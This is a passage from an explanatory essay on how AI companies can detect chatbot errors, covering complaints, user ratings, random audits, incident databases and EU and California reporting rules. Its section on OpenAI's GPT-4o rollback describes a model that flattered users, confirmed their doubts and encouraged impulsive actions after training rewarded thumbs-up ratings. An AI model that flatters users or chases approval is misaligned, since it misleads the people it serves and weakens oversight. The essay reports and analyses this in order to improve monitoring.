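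The people who do complain are also unrepresentative. Texans sent the CFPB about 15 times as many complaints per person in 2025 as people in Vermont. Differences in debt, awareness of the CFPB and the activity of credit repair businesses are more likely explanations than financial firms treating Texans 15 times worse. An AI company that relied on complaint numbers alone could neglect errors in languages whose speakers rarely complain, or miss people who gave up after getting stuck in a loop with its support bot.

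### The GPT-4o rollback

User ratings are easier to collect than complaints, but they can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company had to withdraw in April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

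OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several *reward signals*, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

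OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

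User feedback thus contributed to the problem and then helped to reveal it. Unlike a thumbs-up, which shows that someone liked an answer, a complaint can describe what went wrong. Training on user ratings could also reward confident errors, because raters often prefer answers that sound certain. Companies should therefore check the facts in a disputed answer before using its rating in training.

OpenAI wrote that it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress and had not used them to block a release. It promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when user ratings look good. Google and Anthropic also use feedback from users, but their descriptions of the process don't show how often a report leads to a fix.

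### What random audits add

A random audit checks a sample of the system's answers, so it can find errors nobody noticed. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about doses each month and gets 2,000 wrong, and 1% of the people who get a wrong answer complain. The company sees 20 complaints, but it can't tell from them alone whether the chatbot made 20 errors or 20,000.

If pharmacists check 3,000 randomly chosen answers, they should find about six errors, or 0.2%. Six errors would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%, so the company could estimate that between 700 and 4,400 answers a month are wrong. At $5 per answer, the audit costs $15,000. The pharmacists should compare the answers with an independent source, such as the official leaflet, and record whether each wrong answer included any expression of doubt.

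The audit also shows roughly what share of errors leads to a complaint. If complaints fall by half but the error rate in the audit stays the same, the chatbot has not improved. Some people may have stopped complaining, or the company may be losing complaints.

Audits are poor at finding rare errors. An error that occurs once in a million answers has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. A false accusation against a private person is usually this rare, and a complaint may be the only way to discover it. Companies therefore need both audits and complaints. They can also sample more answers on risky subjects, as long as they adjust for this when calculating the overall error rate.

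### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases let people outside a company see some of its AI's errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that links to news articles. One entry, *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content*, covers the Munich ruling and classifies the case as an incident that harmed a business's reputation.

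The entry's AI-written summary contains a doubtful statement. According to the summary, Google argued that AI-generated content is the user's responsibility, but according to the judgment, Google argued that it displayed other people's information and that users could check the links. Researchers using the monitor should therefore read the original sources. Databases built on news coverage are useful for studying types of harm but not for measuring how common an error is, because news outlets rarely report harms such as a lost refund.

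Legal reporting duties also don't cover most ordinary errors. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

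California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

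| Error | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under California's SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong refund rule costs a passenger $650 | No | No |
| Someone becomes seriously ill after following a wrong dose | Probably, if the system or model is covered | No |
| A chatbot falsely calls a private person a murderer | Arguable, as a breach of data protection rights | No |
| A public agency's AI wrongly stops someone's benefits | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |

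It would be better for large AI companies to report ordinary errors, such as misstated refund rules, in a quarterly summary, because a separate report for each error would overwhelm regulators. The summary could give the number of complaints by error type and model version, how many the company confirmed and fixed, and the error rate in a random audit. Regulators could then compare companies and ask for individual records when a figure looked wrong.

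### Privacy and lawsuits

Complaint records can contain details about health, debts or a false accusation. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published guidance on which personal data senders must mask or leave out of reports on drug side effects. An AI company could keep names and transcripts in the complaint file and give its monitoring team only the coded fields. Those fields can still identify someone if only one person in a small country reported a rare error, so published tables should combine small groups.

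Companies may also worry that a well-organised complaints database will help people sue them. James Keene relies on his earlier complaints to argue that Google knew its AI Overviews about him were false. If Google had sorted every complaint by type, his lawyers could ask for all the similar ones. A company might therefore prefer not to look for patterns.

Leaving complaints unread would be risky for a company, because the original emails and forms would still exist and a court could treat the failure to read them as carelessness. In the United States, a company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit can also face penalties. Good records can help a company's defence by showing that it investigated promptly and fixed the error.

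The law can reduce the fear without hiding the facts. Under US drug rules, a company can report a side effect without admitting that its medicine caused it. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps hospitals' confidential safety analyses out of court, but patients can still use their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' analysis of an error but leave the complaints, chat logs and dates of any fixes available as evidence. Protecting those records as well would go too far, because someone in Keene's position would lose the best evidence of what the company knew.
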